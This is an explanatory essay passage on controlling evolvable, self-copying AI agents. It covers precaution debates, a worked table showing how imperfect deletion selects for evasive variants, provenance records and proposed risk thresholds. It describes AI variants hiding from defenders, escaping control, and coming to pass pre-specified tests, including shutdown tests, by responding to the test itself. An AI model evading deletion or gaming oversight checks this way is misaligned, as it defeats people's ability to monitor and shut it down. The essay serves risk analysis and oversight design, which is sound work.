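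Boudry responds that precaution can itself do harm. When several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of rare blood clots, they left people exposed to a disease that caused far more clots. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a stricter rule, but questions whether technical experts in AI are the right people to judge what it would mean for a machine to have goals.

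The precautionary principle is about how to act under uncertainty, so it isn't evidence that evolving AI is likely or close. The Rio Declaration's version also covers only cost-effective measures. The principle gives a reasonable case for steps that sacrifice little, such as not releasing self-copying agents, which Boudry also supports. Justifying a measure that gave up large benefits would require some estimate of the risk.

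### Controlling copying

Hendrycks proposes designing AI systems' motivations carefully, limiting what the systems can do and creating institutions that encourage cooperation. Müller and colleagues concentrate on reproduction. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over it, because any weaker control will select for traits that help systems escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

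In an example of imperfect control, an ordinary variant of a self-copying program makes 10 copies per round, while an evasive variant makes 8 because it devotes some effort to hiding. Each parent then disappears, and defenders delete some of the new copies.

| Ordinary copies deleted | Evasive copies deleted | Ordinary copies left per parent | Evasive copies left per parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10 | 8 |
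| 90% | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With no deletions, the evasive variant loses share. In the middle row, the defenders' deletions cause it to gain share instead, as Müller and colleagues warn. In the last row it also gains share, but both variants leave fewer than one surviving copy per parent and die out. Control can therefore be imperfect, as long as it keeps every variant below one surviving copy per parent, including variants that arise while the population is shrinking. If 10 evasive copies exist at the start, they leave about 40 more before dying out, and each is another chance for a better way of hiding to appear. Quillette gives the example of smallpox, which people eradicated without vaccinating everyone. This shows that imperfect control can succeed, although smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated.

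Preventing releases is easier than hunting down copies. If each accidental release has a 5% chance of starting a lasting population, 14 releases have about a 51% chance of starting at least one, while two releases have about a 10% chance. A ban on releasing self-copying agents would therefore be worthwhile even if people sometimes broke it. Open-weight models are the hardest to control centrally, because people already have copies that no company or government can recall.

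#### Model variants as heritable material

Müller and colleagues also propose treating model variants as genetic material. Besides a model's original weights, people share adapters (small sets of additional weights), further-trained versions and merges of several models. To show how the proposal could work, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say they want developers of high-impact agents to record where each of these came from, and to keep similar records for an agent's instructions, memory, tools and settings.

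Ofria's final correction supports the idea, because following lines of descent stopped an evasion that testing individual mutants had missed. But his computer recorded every birth. Outside a laboratory, the most worrying variants could be those whose makers keep no records, or those that arose when a program copied itself. An agent whose character fits in a few small text files would be especially easy to copy unnoticed. Records would still help investigators find out which released systems shared a dangerous trait and where it began.

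#### Thresholds

Rana and Singh argue that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings until someone makes it measurable. They propose checking an AI system and the software around it for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself without a person's help.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It can produce variants, for example by rewriting or retraining itself.
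- Something favors some variants over others, such as test scores, sales or avoiding deletion.
- It has access to the outside world through the internet, rented computers, robots or an organization's procedures.

The list is useful because it covers the whole system and the conditions for evolution, which a test of a model's abilities could miss. Rana and Singh mention an agent that revises its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run. That agent has heritable material and a source of variation, but if it never makes copies, there is no population for selection to act on. Checking each property separately is therefore more informative than calling the system evolvable.

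The list is less good at showing who has control. The Darwin Gödel Machine produces variants, keeps them and favors some over others, but people decide how to score them. Asking separately whether anyone can stop a variant from spreading would help distinguish systems that people control from those they don't.

Rana and Singh's release conditions include bans on unsupervised deployment and on agents renting computers themselves. They also require that makers be able to revoke agent versions and that shutdown tests be specified in advance. None of these conditions sets a numerical limit. One natural measure would be the number of working copies that each copy makes without human approval. Below one, a population shrinks on average, and above one it can grow. But the number would depend heavily on the environment. An agent could score above one on a network full of planted flaws and far below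 one on a well-defended network.

Tests specified in advance have the weakness Ofria discovered, since variants can come to pass them by responding to the test itself. Changing or repeating the tests helps, but any result that decides which systems people copy also acts as selection. Developers would learn more if they kept some checks out of those decisions and compared the results with how systems behave after release. Once they use one of these checks to reject systems, it becomes part of the selection, and they need a new one.
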